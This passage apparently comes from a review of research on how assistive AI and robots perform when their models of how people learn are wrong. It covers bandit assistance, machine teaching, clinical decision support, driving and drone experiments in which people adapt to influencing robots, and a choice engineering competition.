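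| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisily optimal | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

A simulated epsilon-greedy learner gains 2.13 points when the robot models it correctly, but loses 3.95 points when the robot assumes it is noisily optimal. That loss is about a tenth of what the best arm would have earned. The same assumption harms four of the five kinds of learner.

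Chan and colleagues found one cause in a variant of the task where the robot must either pull an arm itself or let the person choose. Robots that modelled the person's learning first pulled arms to show the person what reward each gave. They then let the person choose for a while, and finally pulled the arm they inferred was best from those choices. The robot that assumed a noisily optimal person never explored at the start.

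A robot that allows for learning can still do harm if it assumes the wrong learning rule. In the table's 20 pairings of a learner with a robot built for a different rule, the robot helps in nine and does harm in eleven. Chan and colleagues conclude that modelling learning, even incorrectly, is generally better than assuming that the person is noisily optimal. This is true in 16 of the 20 pairings, and three of the four exceptions involve the Gittins-index robot.

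The Gittins index assumption hurts performance in five of the six rows, but the upper-credible-limit learner gains 0.74, although Chan and colleagues write that the assumption does harm across the board.

Mistaking one type of learner for another can hurt the person even when the reverse mistake helps. A robot that assumes Thompson sampling lowers an epsilon-greedy person's score by 2.18 points, while a robot that assumes epsilon-greedy raises a Thompson sampler's score by 0.33. The epsilon-greedy robot helps all four of the learners who play suboptimally alone. If those four were equally common, it would raise their scores by 1.29 points on average, compared with 0.43 for the Thompson-sampling robot. A robot that assumes people are noisily optimal would lower their scores by 1.21. Chan and colleagues do not explain why the epsilon-greedy assumption works so well for other learners.

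In three rows of the table, the robot with the correct model is not the best one. It trails the best robot by only 0.06 points for Thompson sampling and 0.08 for the upper credible limit, but by 0.43 for the Gittins index. A perfectly trained robot with the correct model could not lose to any other, so these gaps must come from imperfect training or chance. Chan and colleagues cite imperfect training to explain why even the correct robot makes the Gittins-index learner slightly worse off. That learner loses only about 3.2 points to regret when playing alone, which leaves little room for improvement. The same caution applies to small differences elsewhere in the table, but not to a swing of six points.

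### What five choices reveal

Chan and colleagues also tested inference separately from assistance. An observer watches a person make five choices and estimates the payoffs of the four arms. The score is the logarithm of the probability density the observer then assigns to the true payoffs. Before the first choice, the observer considers all payoffs equally likely and the score is 0. A negative score therefore means that watching the person made the observer's estimate worse.

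| Actual person | Observer assumes the correct rule | Observer assumes noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Noisily optimal | (same model) | 1.55 |

Ignoring learning makes the estimate worse for every learner and, for three of them, worse than making no observations. Chan and colleagues name only epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling here, but the upper-credible-limit learner has the lowest score. The estimates get worse because early choices are mostly exploration, and an observer who thinks the person already knows the payoffs takes each exploratory choice as evidence that the chosen option is good.

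Poor inference can still lead to useful assistance. The observer misreads the upper-credible-limit learner most, yet this is the only learner who gains from the robot that makes the same assumption as the observer. This may be because the learner's choices are noisy, so a robot that sticks to the most frequent suggestion helps by removing noise, even though its estimates are poor after five rounds.

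Even with the correct model, a robot learns almost nothing from a Thompson sampler's first five choices, because much of the sampler's early behaviour is random. Learners who follow win-stay-lose-shift or the Gittins index are more predictable, and their choices reveal more. Across a range of learners, Chan and colleagues found that the more the first five choices revealed about the best arm, the less regret tended to remain with a robot's help (a correlation of −0.82).

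Even a correct model can do harm if the designer misjudges which of a person's habits are mistakes. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates a cautious person who gives losses more weight than gains and misjudges probabilities. The robot had an exact model of these biases, inferred the person's values from their choices, and then chose as an unbiased player would.

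In a 300-round task where the risky arm was better, the average return rose from 81.98 to 84.12, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Where the safe arm was better, the return fell significantly, from 161.41 to 159.18. An unbiased player would have earned only 155.94, so the person's caution had been useful, and the robot removed some of it.

### The same error in different parameters

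While Chan and colleagues swapped whole learning rules, other researchers have kept the rule and made one of its parameters wrong, which shows how precise each parameter needs to be. In *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, Guan, Raman and Fang (2026) simulate an AI that chooses which medical tests a doctor sees. The doctor predicts an outcome by weighting each test result, and improves a test's weight only by seeing that test. For tests not shown, the doctor fills in a likely result from the ones that are. They prove that when test results are correlated, the best plan may need to vary the tests at first, so that the doctor learns about all of them, before it settles on a fixed selection.

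For the planted errors, Guan and colleagues used a single case with two tests, of which the doctor sees one per patient. The AI planned 600 rounds with one quantity wrong, and they then ran the plan on a doctor who behaved as originally specified. They repeated this 80 times for each kind and size of error. They measured performance as the prediction loss under the correct plan divided by the loss under the flawed one.

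When the AI misjudged the doctor's learning speed by 50%, performance fell by only 1.5%. A 50% error in the correlation that the AI used to calculate losses lowered it by 9.4%. The most damaging 50% error was about how the doctor fills in missing results, and it lowered performance by 19.0%. The simulated doctor always filled them in correctly, so the error was entirely in the AI's model of the doctor. Errors of 10% did little harm, always leaving at least 98.4% of performance.

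The numbers in this case suggest why the fill-in rule matters so much. The correct weights are 1.0 for the first test and 0.8 for the second, but the doctor starts with 0.2 and 1.3. The correlation is 0.8, so for each unit on the first test the doctor expects 0.8 units on the second. A doctor who sees only the first test should therefore give it a total weight of

$$1.0 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1.64$$

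If the doctor learns the first weight but keeps the inflated 1.3 for the second, the total is 1.0 + 0.8 × 1.3 = 2.04, which is much too high. The doctor needs to see the second test for a while.

Suppose the AI believes the doctor fills in only 0.4 units. It calculates the doctor's total as 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.3 = 1.52, which looks nearly right. It also calculates that correcting the doctor's weight on the second test would lower the total to 1.32 and make the predictions worse, so it has a reason to leave the mistake alone.

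An error in learning speed has no such effect. Each time the doctor sees a test, the error in the weight the doctor gives it shrinks by about 9%. An AI that misjudges this rate by half estimates it at 5% or 13%. It still plans to show the second test, but for too long or not long enough.

Learning speed matters far more when the agent must decide in advance when to stop. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies a teacher who picks all the examples before the lesson starts. The learner has several candidate rules for telling moths from butterflies. Each example that contradicts a rule multiplies the learner's confidence in that rule by $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

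Suppose the teacher wants to reduce one wrong rule to a thousandth of its original weight. This takes ten examples if the true rate is 0.5. A teacher who assumes 0.9 stops after three, when the rule still has an eighth of its original weight. A teacher who assumes 0.1 prepares 66 examples.

Devidze and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 160 images and 67 candidate rules. Overestimating the rate left the learner with many errors, and underestimating it made the lesson far too long. They attribute most of the failure to the teacher stopping at the wrong time, and suggest that the teacher check the learner's actual progress instead of relying on the model.

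Mistakes about what the learner believed at the start were much less serious. If the teacher overestimates the initial weight of any rule by at most a fraction $\delta_2$ and underestimates it by at most $\delta_1$, and aims for an error rate of $\epsilon$, then Devidze and colleagues prove that

$$\text{learner's error} \le \epsilon \, \frac{1+\delta_2}{1-\delta_1}$$

With a target error rate of 0.1% and initial weights that are wrong by up to 80%, the learner still ends with an error rate of at most 0.9%. Devidze and colleagues show that no comparable guarantee exists for the learning rate, because for a mistake of any size there are tasks in which the learner ends up wrong at least half the time.

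### A wrong model that still picks the right help

A model can be wrong about a person in many ways and still lead to the right intervention. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) examines when this happens. Its example is physiotherapy, which takes effort now and brings benefits much later. In the paper's simplified model, the "chainworld", a patient's progress is a position on a line with recovery at one end and giving up at the other. The patient exercises when recovery seems worth the effort. At each step, the AI can make the patient value the future more, make exercise feel less burdensome, or do nothing. Each intervention carries a penalty.

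Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy for any chainworld patient divides the line into three stretches, any of which may be empty. Far from recovery, the AI should not intervene, because interventions don't work or aren't worthwhile. It should intervene in the middle stretch, and in the stretch closest to recovery the patient carries on without help. The AI can therefore use the chainworld for a more complicated patient without any loss, provided that the best policy for that patient follows the same pattern. One such patient becomes less likely to quit as recovery gets closer, which the basic chainworld does not represent.

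To test cases outside this guarantee, they simulated 200 patients over 15 episodes each and broke one assumption of the chainworld at a time, mildly or severely. They compared the AI's reward in the sixth episode with that of the best of five alternatives. One of these learned by trial and error without a model of the patient, and another always gave the same intervention. Some results appear below, where values closer to zero are better.

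| What the chainworld gets wrong | Mild error: chainworld | Mild error: best alternative | Severe error: chainworld | Severe error: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of quitting varies randomly | −5.03 | −14.78 | −6.41 | −12.13 |
| Patient chooses with random error | −7.23 | −16.01 | −24.27 | −23.39 |
| Burden of exercise varies randomly | −14.47 | −14.43 | −35.96 | −33.43 |
| Distance from giving up | −10.11 | −15.62 | −27.27 | −24.52 |
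| Distance from recovery | −21.18 | −15.62 | −35.80 | −24.52 |

The chainworld did better than every alternative in 10 of the 12 tests with mild errors (Nofshin and colleagues report nine in their text) and in seven of the 12 with severe ones. It fell clearly behind only when its measure of the distance from recovery was badly wrong. The AI uses this distance to work out which stretch of the line the patient is on, so an error can make it intervene where that is useless and hold back where it would help.

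Rewards were just as low when the burden of exercise varied randomly, but in this case it was because the patient had become hard to help. Even an AI given the correct model of the patient did badly. Nofshin and colleagues suggest tracking things that predict the burden, such as mood.

We can learn little about update rules from these results, because the simulated patients do not learn. They know their own situation, and the effect of an intervention disappears after one step. Nofshin and colleagues point out that real people often respond less and less to repeated prompts. They also tested each error separately, so the results do not show how several errors would combine.

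### A perfect learner with a false starting belief

*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person who is wrong about the AI, rather than an agent that is wrong about the person, as in the earlier simulations. The person is a doctor who sees a computer's prediction of how long a patient will survive, learns from it, and then chooses a dose. The model behind the prediction was fitted to the records of 1,000 earlier patients and does not take their treatment into account. The doctor knows this and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. If the prediction is surprisingly low, the drug may be less effective than the doctor thought, or the earlier patients may have had smaller doses.

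In this simulated world, each unit of the drug adds one month of life. The doctor gives either 10 or 20 units, and chooses 20 only when expecting the extra ten to add more than five months. The extra ten actually add ten months, so 20 is the right dose. A typical earlier patient would have lived four months without the drug, received 12 units, and lived 16 months.

A doctor might underrate the drug, believing it adds 0.3 months per unit, but know for certain that earlier patients received 12 units. Without the prediction, this doctor would give the low dose. With the prediction of 16 months, the doctor would infer that 12 units added 12 months, correct the mistake and give 20 units.

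Another doctor rates the drug correctly but is certain that earlier patients received 30 units. The doctor reasons that if 30 units added only 12 months, each unit adds 0.4 months, so ten more units would add four months. This doctor switches to the low dose, and the patient can expect to live 14 months instead of 24. Without the prediction, the doctor would have made the right choice.

Nyberg and colleagues' simulated doctors are less certain than these two, so they revise both beliefs somewhat, but the outcomes follow the same pattern. The simulation shifted one belief at a time, with 50 runs for each setting. Decision support corrected false beliefs about the drug's effect and improved outcomes. When doctors held certain false beliefs about past doses, it made outcomes worse than no support. False beliefs about other influences on survival changed decisions only when they were extreme.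 Even a moderately false belief about the earlier patients' characteristics could do harm when the prediction came from a model of the wrong form.

A designer who assumed a rational, well-informed doctor would be right about how the doctor updates beliefs, but could still expect the system to help when it does harm. Making the doctor more rational would not help, because the doctor already reasons perfectly. Nyberg and colleagues recommend documenting the training data, asking prospective users what they believe about it, and simulating the consequences before deployment. Their simulation covers only one prediction, so it does not show whether a doctor would discover the mistake after seeing many patients.

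False starting beliefs did little damage in Devidze and colleagues' lessons because each example directly contradicted the wrong rules. By contrast, a single survival prediction has two possible explanations, and which one the doctor accepts depends on the doctor's starting beliefs. The AI that misjudged how doctors fill in missing results had a similar problem because its plan avoided the lessons that might have exposed the error. In these simulations, an error did most harm when it changed which action looked best and nothing later corrected it. An error that only made help start early or end late usually did little harm, unless the agent had to set the stopping point in advance.

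### What simulated learners leave out

Chan and colleagues list using simple bandit strategies in place of real people as a significant limitation. Their table shows how harmful each mistake is, but not how often a robot would make it. The epsilon-greedy robot is the best choice if the four suboptimal learners are equally common, but the Thompson-sampling robot would be better if most people followed the upper-credible-limit rule. Guan and colleagues also chose the size of their errors, up to 50%, and a simulation can't measure how far off a real designer would be.

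Simulated learners also keep the same rule whatever the robot does, but an experiment with 52 people suggests that real learners change theirs. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), people played 30 rounds on six slot machines, alone and with four programs that suggested which machine to play. The players made a provisional choice, saw the suggestion, and could then play any machine.

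Players immediately changed their minds only about once in 30 rounds, but the suggestions affected their later choices. With the most effective program, players took fewer than two rounds on average to try a machine it had suggested. When they played alone, they took 5.4 rounds to reach the machines the program would have suggested.

Pandya and colleagues also sorted the players by eye into 21 who tried nearly everything and then settled on one or two machines, and 31 who kept exploring at a steady rate. In the first group, 57% got their best score with the most effective program, which, like them, explores early and settles later. In the second group, only 16% did, and 39% did best with an epsilon-greedy program that performed much worse when it played alone.

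## Driving and drone experiments in which people adapt to the machine

A driver who brakes the first time an automated car cuts in ahead may accelerate the tenth time. Simulated learners that follow a fixed rule can't show this change, so researchers have had people interact with the same machine dozens of times. Most of this work comes from one group. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) found that drivers gradually stopped giving way to a car designed to slow them down. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) then built a planning method that accounts for people adapting.

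### A car that tries to slow the driver

The car in the 2022 study used a standard method from game theory. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a plan and the other (the follower) picks the best reply. The car leads and assumes that the driver follows:

$$u^{R*} = \arg\max_{u^R} R_R\big(u^R, u^{H*}(u^R)\big), \qquad u^{H*}(u^R) = \arg\max_{u^H} R_H(u^R, u^H)$$

Here $u^R$ and $u^H$ are the car's and the driver's full sequences of steering and acceleration, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their total rewards. This is a static response model because the driver always responds the same way to the same plan by the car.

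At each moment the car's reward was minus the driver's speed, with a penalty of 10 for a collision. The reward therefore rose as the driver slowed down, and was highest if the driver reversed. Sagheb and colleagues give the example of a car that keeps other drivers below the speed limit, but this reward contained no speed limit. The car assumed that the driver cared about the score on the screen, which rose with speed and fell if the driver left the road or collided, with 100 points lost for a collision.

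Forty-five people took part online and ten at a steering wheel with pedals. Each met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. Online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. For people at the wheel, the researchers measured how far along the road they got in a fixed time. The table compares the first encounter with the last. Negative values mean that people passed more often, or got further, in the last encounter.

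| Setting | Online: choosing to pass | In person: distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Z = −4.583, p < .001 | t(9) = −2.4, p < .05 |
| Intersection | Z = −3.838, p < .001 | t(9) = −3.1, p < .05 |
| Roundabout | Z = −1.155, p = .248 | t(9) = −5.6, p < .001 |
| All three | Z = −5.798, p < .001 | t(29) = −5.952, p < .001 |

The online roundabout was the only test without a significant result. People rarely yielded there even at first, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so there was little room for change. When people drove in person, however, the roundabout produced the most consistent improvement. The in-person total overstates the evidence because it counts each of the ten drivers three times. The three separate tests are a better guide, and all show an effect in the same direction.

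People might simply have become better at driving in the simulator. To guard against this, the in-person participants first practised in each setting until they consistently reached expert-level scores. But they practised on empty roads, so they could still have been learning to handle any second car. No comparison group met a differently programmed car over the same 36 encounters.

### Why the same manoeuvre stops working

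The car treats each encounter as a new game, with no record of earlier ones, so it makes the same move whenever the situation repeats. Online participants came to ignore that move, while drivers at the wheel came to anticipate it and avoid the car, for instance by changing lanes and passing on the other side.

Better foresight can't be the whole explanation, because the Stackelberg model already assumes that the driver knows the car's entire plan. A driver who only learned to predict the car would behave more as the model predicts. The model doesn't account for a driver who commits before the car does.

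In the study, a collision subtracts 100 from the driver's score and 10 from the car's. If a driver scores 2 at full speed and 1 when braking, the car scores −2 or −1. When the car is certain to cut in, the driver should brake, because 1 is better than 2 − 100 = −98. But when the driver is certain to keep going, the car should stay out, because −2 is better than −2 − 10 = −12. Whoever commits first therefore gets their way, and after a few encounters a driver can take the lead while the car keeps planning as if the driver were still following.

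In this study, the wrong learner model harmed the car rather than the driver. The car's goal was the opposite of the driver's, so drivers raised their own scores by escaping its influence. The desk robot's goal, by contrast, is the person's own comfort. People have much less reason to resist a useful demonstration than to work around a car that holds them up, so influence may fade more slowly when a machine is helping. Participants could also find out what the car would do by driving straight at it, because a collision only lost them points.

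### Planning for a change in the response rule

Sagheb and colleagues respond by splitting the person's internal state into two parts that change at different speeds. The strategy $z$ is how the person is behaving at the moment, such as driving defensively. The response rule $\phi$ determines how that strategy changes when the robot does something. One driver becomes defensive when a car cuts in, and another becomes aggressive. With $x$ for the physical state, as before:

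$$u^H_t = \pi_H(x_t, z_t)$$

$$z_{t+1} = g_s(x_t, u^R_t, u^H_t, z_t, \phi_t)$$

$$\phi_{t+1} = g_l(x_t, u^R_t, u^H_t, \phi_t)$$

In the first line, the driver acts on the current strategy. In the second, the strategy changes according to the response rule. In the third, the response rule itself changes with experience. Earlier methods include only the first two lines.

The car observes positions and actions but not $z$ or $\phi$, so it keeps a belief over both and updates it by Bayes' rule as the driver acts. The planner looks for the actions with the highest expected reward over the whole series of encounters. Unlike a planner concerned with one encounter, it can take into account that cutting in now may make the driver less willing to yield later, and that an action may be worth taking because the driver's reaction will reveal which rule applies. This kind of problem is called a mixed-observability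 Markov decision process. Nobody can solve large ones exactly, so Sagheb and colleagues use a program that samples possible futures and picks the action that does best on average.

Removing the slower layer gives two earlier families of methods. For the Stackelberg car, $z$ is the car's own planned actions and $\phi$ is empty. Nothing is hidden, because the car has access to its own plan and the model assumes that the driver knows it too. The problem then reduces to the pair of optimisations above.

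Methods that learn a hidden, or "latent", strategy from repeated encounters are the special case in which $\phi$ is constant and a single best guess replaces the belief. The planner then acts as if it will learn the truth at the next step, so it has no reason to test its guess. These methods can follow a driver who changes lanes in a regular pattern, but they have to learn again when the pattern changes.

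With the extra layer, the planner needs $g_l$, a model of how response rules change, and this model can be misspecified just as a simpler learner model can.

### Simulated drivers who turn assertive

Sagheb and colleagues first tested the planner on a simulated driver with a fixed threshold. The driver starts as the follower. If the car cuts in during more than three of the past six encounters, the driver takes the lead and expects the car to give way. After a crash, the driver goes back to following.

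A car that cuts in every time crosses this threshold at the fourth encounter. Its planner still predicts that the driver will brake, so the car keeps cutting in, but the driver expects the car to move and keeps going. A car that cuts in at every second encounter never crosses the threshold, because any six encounters in a row include exactly three cut-ins. A planner that models the threshold can therefore keep its influence by having the car cut in less often.

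Over 100 encounters, the simulated driver made less progress against the two-layer planner than against the Stackelberg car (t(99) = −10.73). The two-layer planner also had fewer collisions (t(99) = −16.01) and earned more reward (t(99) = 14.42). But its model of the driver included the same two response rules, leading and following, that the simulated driver had. The experiment therefore satisfied realizability, and it shows how much the extra layer helps when the planner's model includes the driver's actual response rules.

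In a second set of simulations, Sagheb and colleagues compared the two-layer planner with a latent-strategy method in three tasks. A pursuer tried to trap someone moving around a circle, a car tried to pass a driver who kept changing lanes, and a robot arm tried to reach for the same object as a person. Each task had 50 simulated people, with 100 encounters apiece. The two-layer planner succeeded more often in all three (t(49) = 6.5, 10.9 and 4.4). When people changed their response rules, the latent-strategy method had to relearn both the current strategy and the pattern behind it.

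### Making the robot harder to predict

In 2022, before they had the two-layer planner, Sagheb and colleagues tried a more direct solution. If people work around moves that they can anticipate, a robot might keep its influence by being harder to anticipate. They proposed three versions. One adds random noise to the robot's actions, within limits meant to prevent collisions. Another rewards the robot for following paths unlike those it took before. The third rewards it for keeping the person unsure of what it is trying to do:

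$$R'_R = R_R + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(b_{i+1})$$

Here $b_{i+1}$ is the person's predicted belief, at the next encounter, about the robot's aims, and $\mathcal{H}$ is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Someone who thinks a car is as likely to avoid a collision as not has one bit of uncertainty, while someone who is 90% sure that it will has 0.47 bits. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the robot will give up to keep the person guessing.

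Sagheb and colleagues tested the versions of the car on five kinds of simulated driver. Two imitated the in-person participants on the highway, one copying their first four encounters and the other their last four. A third played the Stackelberg game, a fourth expected the car to repeat its average path from the last three encounters, and a fifth inferred whether the car would cooperate. The belief-based car slowed all five more than either the Stackelberg car or the noisy one did.

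In the drone experiment, 11 people walked back and forth across a room, collecting blocks for a tower, while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. Each person had 25 encounters with each of two drones. The Stackelberg drone always backed away when the person came within a fixed distance. The less predictable drone switched at random between a larger distance and a smaller one, and it spent much less time in reverse than the Stackelberg drone (t(327) = 13.02).

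This is weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems. People appeared to push the Stackelberg drone back more over time, but the difference between the first eight and last eight encounters was not significant (t(10) = −1.45). The reported p-value of .09 is one-sided, and the two-sided value is about .18. The main comparison also treats repeated crossings by the same 11 people as separate observations. Time in reverse depends partly on the distance at which the drone is programmed to back away, not only on how people behaved.

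The drone data in the 2025 paper come from the same experiment. The paper presents the unpredictable drone as a simplified two-layer planner, in which $\phi$ is the person's estimate of the robot's objective and the robot plans only one belief update ahead. On this reading, keeping people uncertain is one way to manage how they adapt.

### Twenty drivers and three controllers

The 2025 paper contains one new experiment with people. Sagheb and colleagues had 20 drivers at a steering wheel meet three cars on a highway and at an intersection. One car used the Stackelberg method, one used the same method with random noise, and one used the full two-layer planner. Each driver met each car 30 times in each setting, or 180 encounters in total. The car's reward was the same as in 2022, so it still earned more reward when the driver slowed down.

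In both settings, drivers made less progress against the two-layer planner than against either of the other cars (p < .001). The choice of controller had a larger statistical effect on the highway (F = 97.7) than at the intersection (F = 25.9). At the intersection, the planner also had fewer collisions than either of the other cars. On the highway, it collided about as often as the noisy car, so its stronger influence did not clearly improve safety there.

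These tests count 600 encounters per setting, although only 20 people produced them, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The tests also compare averages over all the encounters, so the claim that the planner kept its influence while the others lost theirs rests on plots and on example paths from early and late encounters.

The drivers' ratings suggest another explanation for the planner's success. Drivers found it harder to predict than either the Stackelberg car or the noisy one. They also felt they had to change their driving more. The planner may have worked because it modelled how drivers adapt or because drivers couldn't predict it. The noisy car was meant to test the effect of unpredictability on its own, but its small random movements evidently did not make it hard to predict.

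### A predictable car that answers back

An older experiment by a different group shows that a car can keep its influence while following a simple rule. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), people played an online game in which they and an automated car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Whoever started closer had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took.

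Eighteen participants faced a cautious car that always backed off the bridge to avoid a collision. About 15% of people never took advantage of this. The other 16 forced the car back at least once, and every one of them did it again. One explained that the car was "completely submissive". Only 32% of this group described their driving as fair, so they had not mistaken the rules.

Another 37 people met a car that followed the right of way but punished anyone who had pushed it back in the round before. It drove onto the bridge and blocked the way for 18 seconds. Cooper and colleagues computed this response by choosing the policy $\pi_R$ that is best for the car among those that limit what the person can earn:

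$$\max_{\pi_R} V_R\big(\pi_R, M(\pi_R)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_H\big(\pi_R, M(\pi_R)\big) \le \theta$$

Here $M(\pi_R)$ is the person's best reply, $V_R$ and $V_H$ are the expected payoffs, and $\theta$ is the limit, set at two cents. Without a limit, the car's best policy was to take the bridge first every time.

Thirty-one people in this group forced the car back at least once, and 14 of them never did it again (p = .0016 for the difference between the groups). Most of the others stopped after a few rounds. The car also honked while someone was pushing it back and throughout a punishment round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay. In comments after the game, people mostly mentioned the delay.

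This study shows that people learn to exploit a car that always gives way. Sagheb and colleagues cite it as evidence that robots quickly lose their influence, but it supports that claim less directly because the cautious car was not designed to slow anyone. The punishing car complicates the case for unpredictability, because people could learn its simple rule in a round or two, and learning it made them drive more fairly.

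### What unpredictability costs in trust

The closest thing to a replication of the driving experiments comes from partly the same team. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, had 30 people drive in a lane while an automated car tried to merge in front of them, 20 times with each of three controllers. All three controllers used the same two-layer model of the driver. One made the car's willingness to yield obvious. Another kept the driver unsure, with a slight bias towards seeming assertive. The third switched between these two modes, keeping the driver unsure when fewer than 60% of its recent merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

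Drivers got further and further over time against the transparent car, as in Cooper and colleagues' control group. They gave way more to the other two, which did about equally well (p = .811). But people disliked the unpredictable car. On scales from 1 to 7, these were the median ratings:

| Car | Trust | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 5 | 5 |
| Switching | 3 | 4 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 |

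The switching car recovered some of the trust while losing little of its influence. People still felt as tense around it as around the unpredictable car, with a median discomfort of 5, compared with 3 for the transparent car. Mun and colleagues also criticise the earlier planners for erratic behaviour and heavy computation. Their own planner takes about 0.11 seconds per step, and they ran it on a real vehicle that merged ahead of a human driver in ten repeated encounters.

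Mun and colleagues argue that people can take advantage of the car because it is predictable, not because they think it will yield. In a simulation, they tested a car that was both transparent and assertive. The simulated driver covered 1,963 units of road against it, about the same as against the transparent, yielding car (1,958) and much more than against the unpredictable one (1,534).

However, Mun and colleagues had programmed this driver to become aggressive when its uncertainty about the car stayed low and cautious when it was high, so the result largely follows from that programming. The experiment with people had no transparent, assertive car. It also left out the Stackelberg car, so it could not repeat the original finding.

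### Drivers on real roads

Outside simulators, the evidence concerns how people treat automated cars in general. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a field test in the Netherlands with 18 people driving their own cars. They encountered a test car that sometimes carried a fake roof sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker. The same professional drove it the same way throughout. When it looked automated, people judged smaller gaps in front of it to be safe and moved back in closer to it after overtaking. Since only its appearance had changed, they were acting on what they expected of an automated car. Some of those expectations came from the researchers, who in some runs gave people positive or negative information about how the car behaved. With positive information, people drove closer to it than when it looked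 human-driven.

The same pattern appears in ordinary traffic. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, analysed recordings made by Waymo's automated cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres when drivers cut in ahead of a Waymo car (706 cases) and 9.57 metres when they cut in ahead of a human-driven car (3,172 cases). The difference persisted among cars travelling at similar speeds. But gaps under five metres were rarer ahead of Waymo cars (9.1% against 14.4%), so drivers were not taking the most extreme risks more often.

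Drivers may be exploiting the car's caution, or they may have judged correctly that it brakes reliably. Alhuraish and colleagues add that Waymo cars leave more room ahead of them, which could explain some of the difference. Each recording lasts about nine seconds and none follows a driver from one encounter to the next, so the data can't show anyone learning.

Many current models of drivers omit such learning. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) used simulator data from 50 people to fit formulas that predict a driver's acceleration from the recent positions of both cars. The formulas differ depending on whether the automated car always yields, never yields or responds to the driver, but each stays fixed over repeated encounters. A survey of traffic simulation, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and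 Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), identifies mutual adaptation between drivers and automated cars as the critical missing ingredient and notes that large collections of the long-term records needed to study it do not yet exist.

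## Experiments that compare rival learner models by how well they steer people

The driving experiments did not show whether the two-layer planner succeeded because it had the right model of how drivers learn. A contest can test such models more directly by having designers with different ideas about learning try to steer people in the same simple task. The designer who steers them furthest wins. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced such a contest, the Choice Engineering Competition, in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*.

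### Two options with 25 rewards each

Each participant chose between two options 100 times and tried to collect as many rewards as possible, each worth one cent. After every choice, participants learned whether the option they had picked gave a reward, but not whether the other one would have. Each option carried a reward in exactly 25 of the 100 trials, so neither was better overall.

The designers chose which 25 trials would carry a reward for each option. They could reward both options in the same trial, only one, or neither. Their aim was to draw as many choices as possible to one option, the target. Dan and Loewenstein compare this to organising a weekly seminar with a limited number of interesting speakers. The organiser can't add good speakers, but can schedule them so that students keep coming.

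The timing of rewards matters because people learn only about the option they choose. Someone who tries the other option a few times early and finds no reward will choose it less often, and so will miss many of its later rewards.

Designers could compete in two tracks. In the static track, they fixed the whole reward schedule in advance, so everyone who played it had the same rewards in the same trials. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that placed each trial's rewards based on the participant's earlier choices and rewards.

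Dan and Loewenstein also distinguish two kinds of designer. A "choice architect" works from psychological principles or intuition, and might put the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end. A "choice engineer" writes down a learner model, simulates people who follow it, and searches for the schedule that gets them to choose the target most often. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules, far too many to try on real people, so the engineer has to rely on the model.

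Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein simulated what happens when the learner model is wrong. Their simulated person followed Q-learning, which in this task means revising an estimate for each option by error correction and choosing the option with the higher estimate more often. They tried schedules designed for Q-learning, schedules designed for another learner model, CATIE, and the architect's simple rule. The table gives the share of choices that went to the target, where 50% means no influence.

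| How the designer chose the schedule | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| With the correct model (Q-learning) | 64% | 70% |
| With the wrong model (CATIE) | 53% | 52% |
| Target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% | – |

Seeing the person's choices added six points for a designer with the correct model and nothing for one with the wrong model. Both of the wrong model's schedules did slightly worse than the simple rule.

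### CATIE wins the static track

CATIE stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration, the four tendencies the model combines. A contingent average is the average reward an option has given in similar circumstances, for example after the same run of recent outcomes. Trend means favouring an option whose rewards have been improving and avoiding one whose rewards have been getting worse. Inertia means repeating the last choice, and exploration means trying an option to see what it gives.

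Contingent averages allow a learner to pick up patterns that Q-learning misses. Suppose an option pays on every third try, and a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.2 keeps choosing it. Its estimate settles into a cycle of 0.41 after a reward, 0.33 after one miss and 0.26 after two, so it is lowest when the next reward is due. A learner who considers the last two outcomes will expect that reward, because one has always come after two misses in a row.

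The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person played against one schedule. As results came in, the organisers assigned more people to the schedules that were doing best.

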